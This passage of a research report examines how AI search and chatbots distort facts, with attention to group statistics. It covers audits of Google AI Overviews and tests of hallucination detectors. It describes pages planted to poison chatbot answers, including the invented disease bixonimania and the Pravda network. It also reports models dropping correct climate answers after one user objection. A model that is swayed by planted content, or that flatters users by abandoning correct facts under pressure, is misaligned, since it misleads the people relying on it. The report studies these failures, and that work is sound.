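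Telling the models to judge the sources and ignore repetition reduced the effect, but in most cases did not restore the original ranking. Most of the models also rarely chose "Can't be answered" when it was an option, although they had no way to know which table was right. The test is limited because the models answered multiple-choice questions without step-by-step reasoning and the two claims were always equally plausible. A current search product might do better when one of the claims is absurd.

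### Qualifications lost in summaries

Even if the search finds only good pages, the model still has to shorten them. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts from leading journals, half of them medical, and 100 full medical articles.

They counted a summary as too broad if it introduced one of three changes that the original did not contain:

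- It dropped a quantity or a limit on who was studied, so that "75% of the participants improved" might become "patients improve".
- It moved a result from the past tense to the present, as if it held everywhere and now.
- It turned a description into a recommendation.

One abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, at two specific weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for that group and left out the doses and the 26-week period. A summary can similarly leave out the town and year from a sentence about an ethnic group.

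In 80 of the 100 medical abstracts, the conclusion used none of these broad forms. The table shows how many of those 80 conclusions each newer model broadened, first with a plain request for a summary and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Broadened, plain request | Broadened, told to be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
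| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse and, across all the models and abstracts, nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (the chance of drawing one divided by the chance of not drawing one). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, much as people told not to think of an elephant think of one, but they did not test this.

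Summaries of the medical articles by human experts, published in *NEJM Journal Watch*, did not draw significantly broader conclusions than the articles themselves. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high for the three models in this comparison as for the experts. However, the experts were writing for other doctors, and a university press office might have exaggerated more.

Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the broader claims were false. Some are probably true, since a well-supported result often applies beyond the people in the study. The tests ran in 2024 and early 2025, and companies have since replaced the models. The large gap between Llama and Claude shows that language models do not inevitably produce broad summaries.

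The most common change in these summaries was that models replaced a statement about a definite number of people with an unquantified one about a whole category, like "mosquitoes carry malaria". In a follow-up, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) warn that such sentences invite overgeneralisation, especially when different audiences read them differently. This matters particularly for group statistics, because a reader of "group A commits more burglaries" can't tell whether the difference is twofold or 2%, or that 99% of the group committed none.

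### Planted pages

Guerra and colleagues' pages were harmless, but other people have planted false information that reached real users. In spring 2024 the researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström uploaded two fake papers about "bixonimania", an eye condition she made up. According to Futurism, the papers referred to *Star Trek* and *The Simpsons* so that readers would notice the joke. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Microsoft's Copilot was discussing the condition by April. Gemini and Perplexity repeated it too. When the journal *Nature* asked about bixonimania in 2026, ChatGPT answered that the condition was probably made up, but a few days later it described the disease as real.

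Perplexity gave bixonimania a prevalence of one in 90,000, according to The Slop, a site that collects AI failures. Because the disease does not exist, the system must have copied the number from a bad source or invented it. The same site reports that a genuine medical paper then described bixonimania as an emerging condition, and that the journal *Cureus* retracted the paper in March 2026. A false claim can therefore move from a planted page into the research literature, where later searches will find it in a more respectable source.

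Someone who spreads a false claim online can also cite the resulting AI answer as evidence for it. Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, describes a man who, according to the FBI, posed as a professional American football player and, with an accomplice, defrauded at least 26 women. His false posts on social media led search engines and AI systems to confirm the story to some victims who looked him up. He also posted screenshots of a Google AI Overview that called him a player.

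Researchers disagree about how far propagandists can get false claims into chatbot answers on a large scale. The dispute concerns the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported for NewsGuard that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. They argue that the network's articles are aimed more at AI systems than at human readers. According to The Decoder, the test used 15 false stories, which the chatbots debunked in 48% of answers and gave no clear verdict on in 18%.

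Alyukov and colleagues (2025) found a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They put 13 questions to four chatbots in Britain and Switzerland, eight times each, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% linked to a Pravda site, usually with a caution. Almost all of these links appeared in answers to narrow questions about details that few other outlets had covered. They conclude that this lack of coverage, or data void, is the main cause, because successful manipulation should also have affected answers on well-covered subjects.

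The two teams used different questions and chatbots, so the gap between 33% and 5% doesn't measure a change over time. Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of choosing obscure questions, of not publishing them all, and of counting some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. But their results don't rule out deliberate targeting, because a publisher who sought out gaps in coverage would produce the same pattern, with links on obscure subjects and few on famous ones.

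Both explanations can be true. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, describes earlier research on hostile states that may be targeting data voids. Riddle, a site about Russian affairs, discusses a European study in which chatbots drew on pro-Kremlin sites more often for subjects with little other coverage. It says this finding does not contradict NewsGuard's. Lawfare attributes some failures to stories that had spread widely online and others to direct attempts to corrupt AI systems. The experiment with 56 invented claims also suggests that the two explanations are compatible, because the researchers filled their data voids on purpose.

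Planted pages might also get into training data, where a company cannot simply block the website. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training, held about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Whether models learned from them is unknown, because the large public model DFRLab tested predates most of the pages. That model reproduced an older article from the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word, but nothing from another Russian campaign with nearly 10,000 archived pages, so a page's presence in the archive does not mean that a model has learned it.

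### False premises and pressure from the user

A user's question can contain the error. For example, "Why are 18% of group A criminals?" confuses group A's share of criminals with the share of group A who are criminals. This wording makes the search more likely to return pages with the same mistake, and it prompts the model to explain the figure rather than check it. An answer that lists poverty and unemployment as causes may sound sympathetic to group A while confirming a false figure about it.

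In 2025, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested how chatbots respond to false medical premises. They wrote fictional patient histories that each contained one made-up disease, symptom or test. The chatbots repeated the made-up terms and often added confident explanations of them, according to Lenz, a fact-checking site.

The tone of a question made less difference in the experiment by Guerra and colleagues. The table combines their results for the three systems.

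| Tone of the question | Answers with planted content or a link to it | Share of answers repeating the content that gave a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Excited | 34% | 25% |
| Neutral | 31% | 16% |
| Sceptical | 28% | 41% |

The differences in the middle column could be due to chance. Sceptical questions got more warnings, but most of the answers to them that repeated the invention still gave none. Questions that assumed a conspiracy led to planted content less often than other kinds. Guerra and colleagues suggest that such wording may trigger safeguards, but they did not test this.

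Users can also challenge an answer. The largest recent test of such pressure is about climate science, so it is only indirect evidence for group statistics. UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and University College London presented the test at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. It covered up to 33 models in 13 languages, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). Kitson's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (2026) reports that the models answered 90% of neutral questions correctly.

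In one part of the study, the researchers repeatedly disputed correct answers from 15 models. EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026) reports that about 80% of the reversals came after the first objection. A user can therefore get a wrong answer by objecting once, even without a good argument.

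The IBTimes UK headline *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) makes the result sound worse than it was, because every model agreed with false claims on some questions but not all. If the 15 models started at about 90% accuracy, a fall of 31 to 35 points left them right 55% to 59% of the time.

Models might respond differently to pressure about race. Developers train them to be careful with hostile claims about groups. This could help a model keep a correct figure when a user insists on a higher crime rate, but it could also make the model more willing to drop a correct figure that a user calls racist. The climate test can't show which effect is stronger, because its questions didn't include accusations of racism.

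The language of the question also mattered. InternetUA reports that five of the models, tested in all 13 languages, scored above 88% in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese but only 78.3% in Swahili. A Kenyan who asks in Swahili may get a worse answer than someone who asks the same question in English, and may have fewer reliable pages to check it against.

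## Audits of AI search products in use

An audit of an AI search product samples the product's answers and counts the faults. Its questions are more ordinary than those in the experiments with planted pages and false premises, where researchers chose questions likely to cause errors. Most audits check whether an answer matches the pages it cites. Some also rate the credibility of those pages, and a few check whether the answer is true.

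### Do the claims match the cited pages?

Xu and colleagues carried out the most detailed audit of this kind on Google's AI Overviews. Every day from March 13 to April 21, 2026, they collected the searches trending in the United States and entered them into Google from a browser with no history. Of the 55,393 searches, 7,583 produced an overview.

They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to check the overviews in two steps. It first split each overview into atomic claims, about 13 on average, and reworded them so that each made sense on its own. It then compared every claim with the full text of all the pages that the overview cited, and gave it one of five labels:

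- Clear (84.6% of claims): a cited page directly supports the claim.
- Vague (4.4%): the cited pages support it only in broader or less exact terms.
- Omitted (7.0%): no cited page mentions it.
- Incorrect (2.7%): a cited page contradicts it.
- Ambiguous (1.4%): the cited pages contradict each other.

Xu and colleagues count Omitted, Incorrect and Ambiguous claims as unsupported, and these make up 11.0% of the 98,020 claims. About 42% of the overviews had no unsupported claims, while in 3% more than half the claims were unsupported.

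Two people checked samples of Grok's work. In 100 overviews, they found that 24 of the 1,379 claims Grok extracted were badly formed and none misstated the overview. But Grok missed another 273 facts, about one in six, so the audit never tested those. They also reviewed 100 of Grok's labels, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. The other two were too lenient, so overly strict labeling probably doesn't explain the 11%.

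Missing pages are a bigger problem. Xu and colleagues did not collect the text of Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and other social media pages, so a claim that came from a video could count as unsupported. To see how much this might matter, they assumed that whenever an overview cited at least one such site, the site supported every claim in the overview that Grok had labelled Omitted or Incorrect. This removes 5,658 of the 10,816 unsupported claims and leaves 5,158, or 5.3% of all claims, which the researchers treat as a floor. Even some of those may be accurate reports of live data, because pages about the weather or school closings had often changed by the time the researchers saved them.

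The procedure would catch some distorted group statistics and miss others. Xu and colleagues instructed Grok to check that each number belongs to the right entity, so an overview that attributed group A's rate to group B should fail. But the Vague label can hide a changed date. One overview stated that the 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m., although the only page with that time was about the 2025 ceremony. Another page gave the show's usual length, and the claim counted as supported. The guess is reasonable for an awards ceremony, but moving a crime rate from one year to another in the same way would distort it.

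Grok also had instructions to leave out advice, opinions and generic statements when extracting claims. An overview that consisted only of advice to lock the door when alone with an African would therefore have yielded no claims to check.

### Politics and other sensitive subjects

Google showed overviews for only 7.5% of the political searches, and 93.65% of the claims in them were supported. For health searches, the figures were 26.6% and 94.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that Google may apply stricter requirements to subjects where errors do more harm.

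The political figure is encouraging, but it comes from only 162 overviews. Trending searches also tend to follow the day's news, whereas people can ask about a group's crime rate or average income at any time. Across all subjects, 64.7% of questions produced an overview, compared with 9.5% of other searches, and the rate rose to 73% for questions beginning with "why". If sensitive subjects follow the same pattern, someone who asks why a group commits more crime is much more likely to get an overview than someone who types the group's name and "crime statistics".

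Google can also change its approach to a sensitive subject quickly. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same 11,372 searches in 2024 and 2025. The share of Covid searches that produced an AI overview rose from 1% to 66%. In 2025, only half of the Covid overviews showed any references, compared with 92% of overviews on other subjects. Aral and colleagues link the increase to a change in US government policy on misinformation, but their only evidence is the timing.

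The answers themselves change even faster. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, when a search recurred on another day and produced an overview both times, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases. An audit therefore can't establish what any particular user saw, only how often faults occur across many answers.

### How credible are the cited websites?

The two audits disagree about the quality of the sources cited in Google's AI Overviews. Aral and colleagues found that the overviews cited fewer highly credible websites and more websites of low credibility than ordinary search results did. Xu and colleagues found the opposite. They used a scale from 0 to 1, on which Reuters scores 1.00, the *New York Times* 0.86 and Facebook 0.41. The overviews' sources averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the links on the first page of ordinary results.

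The difference depends partly on how many links are counted. In Xu and colleagues' audit, the overviews had a clear advantage only over the full first page of results, which had about 32 links, half of them to social media and video sites. Few readers go through all of those. The first link alone had an average score of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the overviews in the same searches. The first three links also scored slightly higher than the overviews, and the first five scored almost the same.

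A later audit of health questions, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), fits this pattern. It compared the sources cited in overviews with the top five ordinary results. The overviews' sources scored slightly lower on four of six measures of credibility, such as whether a page had a qualified author. Google's overviews cited commercial health publishers more often, and hospitals and government health services less often.

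The choice of rating accounts for another part. Aral and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources, and combined its medium and low grades into one "low" category, so an outlet with occasional lapses counted the same as a conspiracy site. They also found ratings for only 18.7% of the overviews' references. Xu and colleagues had scores for 60% and used a finer scale.

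But the rating can't explain all of the disagreement between the studies. When Xu and colleagues repeated their analysis with Media Bias/Fact Check's grades for factual reporting, the overviews still scored higher. A third rating, based on which news sites link to each other, showed no significant difference. The rest of the disagreement may come from the searches, since Aral and colleagues used questions from existing collections and ran them in up to 243 countries, while Xu and colleagues used trending US searches several months later.

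Both results are of little use for judging the websites that false group statistics come from, because both ratings mainly cover news outlets. A site devoted to race and IQ may have no rating. The audits leave unrated sites out of the comparison, so an overview could cite such a site without lowering Google's average.

### Are the answers true?

In April 2026 the *New York Times* published an accuracy test of Google's AI Overviews that it had commissioned from Oumi, an AI start-up. The Star reprinted the article as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). Oumi used SimpleQA, the set of 4,326 short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues used to study guessing. It found that 85% of the overviews were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded its model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

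In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 had an error rate of 28% without search. If the questions were similar, retrieval removed about two-thirds of the errors. A careful reader of the sources would have avoided some of those that remained. For example, Google's overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The museum opened in 1986, and one of the cited pages, on Wikipedia, gave both years.

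According to *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), Oumi took screenshots of the overviews, converted them to text and had GPT-5 compare each answer with the answer key. This comparison ignored any other facts in the overview. A second model then checked whether the cited passages supported each claim. Of the 1,609 Gemini 3 overviews Oumi could assess, about 91% gave the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported by the passages they cited.

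The article also reports that the share of correct answers with incomplete support rose from 37% to 56% after the upgrade. Webb's account gives the same percentages, but as shares of all answers in a comparison of just 158 questions. As shares of correct answers, they would be 42% and 60%. The increase is large either way, but it is based on far fewer questions than the article's figure of 4,326 searches suggests.

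Google replied that the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and does not reflect what people search for. Webb answered that Gemini models' scores on Google's corrected version of the test are within about 3 percentage points of their SimpleQA scores. Errors in the answer key therefore probably don't change the result much.

Google's second objection is stronger. A set of difficult trivia questions can't measure how often overviews are wrong in everyday use. The newspaper applied the error rate to more than 5 trillion searches a year and arrived at tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. This assumes every search produces an overview. If only 13.7% do, as in Xu and colleagues' sample, the same calculation gives about 7 million an hour. That figure still assumes ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA questions.

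### Accuracy without fidelity

In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues tested the same overviews with 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, a test for which doctors had written lists of what a good answer should and should not contain. Google showed an overview for 96.4% of the questions. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews' accuracy against the doctors' lists, and a model from Oumi measured their fidelity by checking whether the cited pages supported each statement.

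Overviews with more supported statements were no more accurate (correlation 0.01), and those that cited nothing scored as well as the rest. Among shorter questions, support was weakly correlated with the combined score for accuracy and completeness (0.06).

Agnoli and colleagues offer several possible explanations, including that the model may write much of an answer from memory, or that Google's system may look for suitable links after the answer is written. They could not test either idea. If either is right, a link under a group statistic doesn't show where the model got the number, and an apparent source error could be a figure the model learned in training.

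The study also shows that a general check can miss specific errors. When the doctors' criteria required only that an overview be free of factual errors, 93.4% passed. For 2,065 questions, the doctors had also named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to check a patient's blood every two weeks when a drug could become toxic within days. GPT-4.1 found at least one such claim in 22.2% of the overviews for those questions. Among the overviews that had passed the general check, 28% contained one. Group statistics are also prone to predictable errors, such as a swapped denominator, which a grader may miss without looking for them specifically.

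### News, conspiracy theories and false rumours

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC used human graders. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions in May and June 2025. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers in 14 languages. The broadcasters left out AI Overviews because Google often showed none for news questions.

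The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with significant ones in 31% of answers, followed by problems with accuracy in 20% and missing context in 14%. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, three times ChatGPT's rate, but the four chatbots were about equally accurate.

One of the hardest questions the broadcasters asked was how many people had died in the earthquake in Myanmar, and 47% of the answers had a significant problem other than sourcing. The death toll had risen for weeks, so an old report could supply a figure that was once correct. In another answer, Copilot wrote that a trial of a bird flu vaccine "is underway in Oxford", citing a BBC article from 2006. Both cases involve presenting outdated information as current, which is also a common way to distort a statistic about a group.

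Unlike in ordinary use, the broadcasters asked the chatbots to use the broadcasters' own reports where possible and lifted any technical blocks that normally kept the chatbots out. The broadcasters also compete with these products for readers and use the results to call for regulation. Another group of graders might have set a different threshold for a "significant" problem, though this doesn't make the broadcasters' grades wrong. The results are also old, and in a comparison limited to the BBC's own answers, the share with significant problems had already fallen from 51% to 37% in six months.

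In *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026), researchers at ADM+S, an Australian research centre, examined how Google handles searches that contain a conspiracy theory. For a week in January 2026, they searched for "chemtrails", the idea that aircraft trails are part of a secret programme to change the weather, and "15-minute cities", an approach to urban planning that some people believe is a plot to control residents. They compared neutral searches with others that hinted at belief in the theory, such as "15 minute city segregation".

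Most overviews rejected the theories, though often with little explanation. Those on chemtrails rarely mentioned the theory. But 12.5% of those on 15-minute cities presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. The researchers don't report how many overviews this percentage is based on, and it could be as few as eight. The problem occurred mainly with less familiar theories and with queries whose wording suggested belief. Google told the researchers that overviews, like ordinary search, are meant to match web content to the words of the query.

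In February 2026, reporters at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began testing ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models on claims already spreading online. Shortly before publishing an article about a claim, they asked the models a neutral question about it. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors. Most concerned fake or mislabelled images, and several involved minorities. Grok and one Gemini model treated AI-generated videos of large crowds of Muslims praying in London streets as real, and Grok did the same with a fake video of migrants crossing the English Channel in a small boat.

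Full Fact reports the errors but not the total number of questions, so no error rate can be calculated. None of its examples is a false figure about a group, although a fake crowd can give a viewer a false idea of a group's size. The reporters repeated the questions after their articles appeared. In some cases the error remained, but in several the models gave the right answer and cited the article, which suggests that one reliable page can be enough to fill a data void, the kind of gap that a single planted page can exploit.

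### Testing the product or the model

Google and OpenAI both objected that Full Fact had tested the wrong thing, because its reporters had used an application programming interface (API), which software developers use to send questions to a model. Google added that some of the Gemini models were out of date, and that the Gemini website gave correct answers when the company tried the same claims. Google tried them after Full Fact had contacted it, when some of the fact checks were already online.

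In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.3 Instant's answers on ChatGPT's website with those from the API. They used two sets of questions about bias and safety, 401 in total, and asked each question three times on both channels, with and without web search. Accuracy differed between the channels by only 2 to 3 percentage points on average. Without search, the website did worse on both sets, but with search it did better on one of them.

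Individual answers changed more than the averages did. In some conditions, 21% of the questions got different answers when the researchers repeated them. The website and the API also cited different sources for the same question, even when their answers agreed. Turning on search lowered accuracy by up to 8 points. Google and OpenAI are right that an API test can't show what a particular user would have seen, but this study gives no reason to expect the public website to be consistently more accurate than the API.

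### Why the error rates can't be compared

| Audit | Date of answers | Sample | Yardstick | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | 98,020 claims in AI Overviews on trending searches | All the pages the overview cites | 11.0% of claims unsupported |
| Webb (Oumi's test) | February 2026 | 1,609 AI Overviews on trivia questions | Answer key; cited passages | 9% of answers wrong; 33% of claims unsupported |
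| Agnoli and colleagues | September 2026 | 12,175 cited statements in AI Overviews on health | Pages cited for the statement | About 43% of statements unsupported |
| EBU | May–June 2025 | 2,709 chatbot answers on news | Journalists' judgment | 45% of answers with a significant problem; 20% for accuracy |
| Kasianenko and colleagues (ADM+S) | January 2026 | AI Overviews on 15-minute cities | Researchers' judgment | 12.5% present false claims as one side of a debate |
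| Full Fact | From February 2026 | Chatbot answers about false or doubtful claims | Full Fact's own investigations | 39 major errors, no rate |

Some audits calculate error rates per claim and others per answer, and this difference alone can change the result several times over. In Xu and colleagues' data, 11% of claims were unsupported, but 58% of overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. The rates in the table therefore don't show that overviews about health are four times as bad as overviews about trending subjects.

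The auditors also searched different amounts of text for support. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited in the overview supported it. Agnoli and colleagues checked only the pages that Google had attached to that claim, and Oumi checked only the passages that Google's links highlighted. If an overview gave the correct arrest rate for group A but attached it to the wrong one of its eight links, the claim would pass the first audit and fail the other two.

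The checking software differs as well. Human reviewers found support for 67 out of 100 of Agnoli and colleagues' statements, whereas the software found support for 54. The 43% in the table is an estimate corrected for the software's strictness, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 55%.

Finally, the questions differed in difficulty. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of the claims in 74 health overviews, and Agnoli and colleagues estimate 57% for theirs. The trending searches were usually a few words long, while the HealthBench questions averaged 44 words and often described a patient's situation in detail. Support fell somewhat as the HealthBench questions became more complex.

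### What these audits would miss in a group statistic

If Google again showed an overview that gave Sierra Leone's average IQ as 45.07 and cited a page with Richard Lynn's figures, the checker that Xu and colleagues used would find that number on the page and label the claim Clear. The audit would then count a discredited figure as a success. If the overview instead warned that nobody has a sound estimate for Sierra Leone, but cited only that page, the checker would label the warning Omitted and count it as a fault.

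An accuracy test like Oumi's would not necessarily do better. It needs one correct answer to each question, and for Sierra Leone the best answer is that no reliable figure exists. If its answer key came from Lynn's dataset, the test would count 45.07 as correct. Someone who knows the subject has to decide what a good answer is, as the doctors did for HealthBench.

No published audit of an AI search product appears to have sampled questions about group statistics, so we don't know how often such answers are wrong, or whether they are wrong more often for some groups than others. The closest study, by Encarnación and colleagues, included 198 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias. In a typical BBQ question, the model reads about two people from different groups and has to say which of them did something. This tests whether the model falls back on a stereotype, but doesn't require it to give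 a figure.

Xu and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could pick out the claims about racial, national and religious groups. They might not find many, because just over half of the searches were about sport and only 442 of the 7,583 overviews were about politics, law or government.

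## Tests of software that detects invented figures

Checking the figures in an AI-generated answer by hand is slow, so researchers have built software to do it. Some programs compare each claim with web pages, as the checker in Xu and colleagues' audit did. Others ask the model the same question several times or read signals inside the model, so they need no reference text. Researchers have mostly tested these programs on biographies, news, finance, trivia and mathematics rather than on statistics about racial or national groups.

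### Checking claims one at a time

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, were the first to check long AI-written texts by atomic claim. They asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. A language model drafted a list of the atomic claims in each biography, workers revised the list, and other workers looked for each claim in Wikipedia. A biography's score is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports. Scoring whole sentences would have been less precise, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

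ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and the search engine Perplexity 71.5%. Companies have long since replaced both versions, but the method is still in use. It gives every claim the same weight, so an answer with 29 correct claims and one false crime rate scores 97%. It also assumes that the reference text doesn't contradict itself, but the literature on national IQ does.

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also wrote a program to check the biographies. The program estimated a system's average score to within 2 percentage points, although wrongly accepted claims and wrongly rejected ones cancel out in an average.

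SAFE, a program from 2024, checks claims using Google Search instead of Wikipedia. It splits an answer into claims, runs several searches for each one and judges the claim from the short extracts on the results page. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) compared SAFE's verdicts with those of three people on 786 claims from biographies. SAFE agreed with the majority on 84% of the claims, but it took about 29 minutes and cost about 49 US cents per answer.

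Splitting text into claims can also make a claim incomplete before anyone checks it. *VeriFact* (2025) reports that 13% of the claims SAFE extracted were incomplete. A splitter might, for instance, drop the year from a crime rate. Newer models still split text differently from people. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro scored at best 81.8 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missing and extra claims.

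In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) describe a program that splits a sentence only when its structure is complicated. The program lists the pairs of things the sentence connects, such as a person and a date, and draws them as a network. If the network is small and in one piece, the program checks the whole sentence, which keeps the claim's context. Otherwise it checks each connection separately and runs a new search for any that remain uncertain. ElementCheck had the best average score of the systems they compared.

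Checkers that work on biographies can fail on harder material. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested several on 621 claims from long AI-written research reports.

| Checker | Correct verdicts | Supported claims it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 41% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 99% |
| DeepFact-Eval, using GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 88% |
| DeepFact-Eval, using GPT-5 | 87.2% | 92% |

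Judging by the published scores, about 61% of the claims were supported. A program that accepted every claim would therefore have scored higher than SAFE and VeriScore, which rejected most of the supported claims because the search extracts did not contain the evidence. The same problem can affect group statistics, because their definitions and denominators are often deep inside a document.

DeepFact-Eval, which Huang and colleagues built, reads whole documents and summarises each one. It then asks follow-up questions about details the summary left out, and searches again if it hasn't found enough evidence. With GPT-4.1, this cost $1.16 per claim, or about $15 for an AI Overview with 13 claims. Checking claims in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3%. The project had used DeepFact-Eval in earlier rounds to revise the benchmark's labels, which may have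 biased the results in its favour.

Human experts did badly on this material too. Huang and colleagues hid 143 claims with known answers, 120 of them false, among the claims they gave to specialists with PhD-level training. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. At least 33 of their 56 errors must have been false claims they accepted, since only 23 of the hidden claims were true. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing the programs' evidence.

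### Asking the same question several times

An invented figure may change each time someone asks for it, as Adam Kalai's birthday did. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) used this in *SelfCheckGPT*, a test that needs no reference text. They had GPT-3 write an encyclopedia passage about each of 238 subjects, then 20 more versions of each passage. In one form of the test, a language model decides whether each of the 20 versions supports a sentence from the original passage. If 15 do not, the sentence scores 0.75, which suggests that it is invented.

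Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a related measure that ignores differences in wording. Their program works in three steps:

1. It asks the model the same question, typically ten times.
2. It puts two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one meaning.
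3. It calculates how widely the answers are spread over the clusters.

In its simplest form, the measure is:

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

In this formula, p is the share of answers in a cluster, and Σ sums over all the clusters. The table applies the formula to ten answers about group A's offending rate, which is 1% in the invented town.

| Ten answers | Working | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
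| Six say 1%, three say 2%, one says 7% | −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.90 |
| All ten say 1% | −(1 × ln 1) | 0 |
| All ten say 18% | −(1 × ln 1) | 0 |

The answer in the last row is false, but it gets the same score as the correct answer above it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the measure to catch arbitrary errors, not errors that a model has learned from bad text. If a model has learned the false figure of 45.07 for Sierra Leone's average IQ and repeats it every time, semantic entropy will be zero.

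Researchers usually score a detector by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across five sets of questions and six models, compared with 0.69 for a measure that treats every rewording as a new answer. The models were versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are all obsolete.

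Detection results are worse for newer models. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and three other models, mostly on sets of 150 to 200 questions. The table shows AUROC for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Version that keeps degrees of similarity | Variation in word confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about finance and law | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
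| Financial summaries | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Amounts on handwritten cheques | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

On the first three tests, which are full of dates and amounts, semantic entropy did no better than guessing. Across the study's seven tests, all the sampled answers fell into one cluster for 39% to 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations.

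Some of those answers may have contained different numbers. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by a similarity score instead of testing whether they implied each other. Two sentences that differ only in a digit can have a high similarity score. That would explain why a version that keeps degrees of similarity did much better on cheques and financial summaries.

The last column of the table shows how much the model's average confidence in its words varied from one answer to the next. This measure can reveal uncertainty when all the answers agree, but it misses an error that the model repeats with steady confidence. No method was best on every test, and the best method's margin of error on each test overlapped with that of at least one other method.

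Other studies confirm that detectors miss repeated errors. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama 3 8B, a small 2024 model, gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its hallucinations. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) tested a filter that blocked answers that were unstable or overlapped little with the supplied text. When two sources contradicted each other, GPT-4o should have abstained, but it usually picked one source and stuck to it. The filter let through seven out of ten such answers. Ten questions is a very small sample, and GPT-4o is out of date, but a model given a blog post and a police table with different crime rates could make the same mistake.

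### Reading the model's internal state

A language model represents text at each of its layers as long lists of numbers called hidden states. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell introduced SAPLMA, a method that trains a small classifier to predict from these numbers whether a sentence is true.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) used a version of this procedure. For each model and dataset, the researchers collected 400 question-answer pairs and labelled each answer as correct or hallucinated. They ran each pair through the model, saved the hidden state at the answer's last word, and trained a separate classifier for each layer. They held out a fifth of the examples for the final test.

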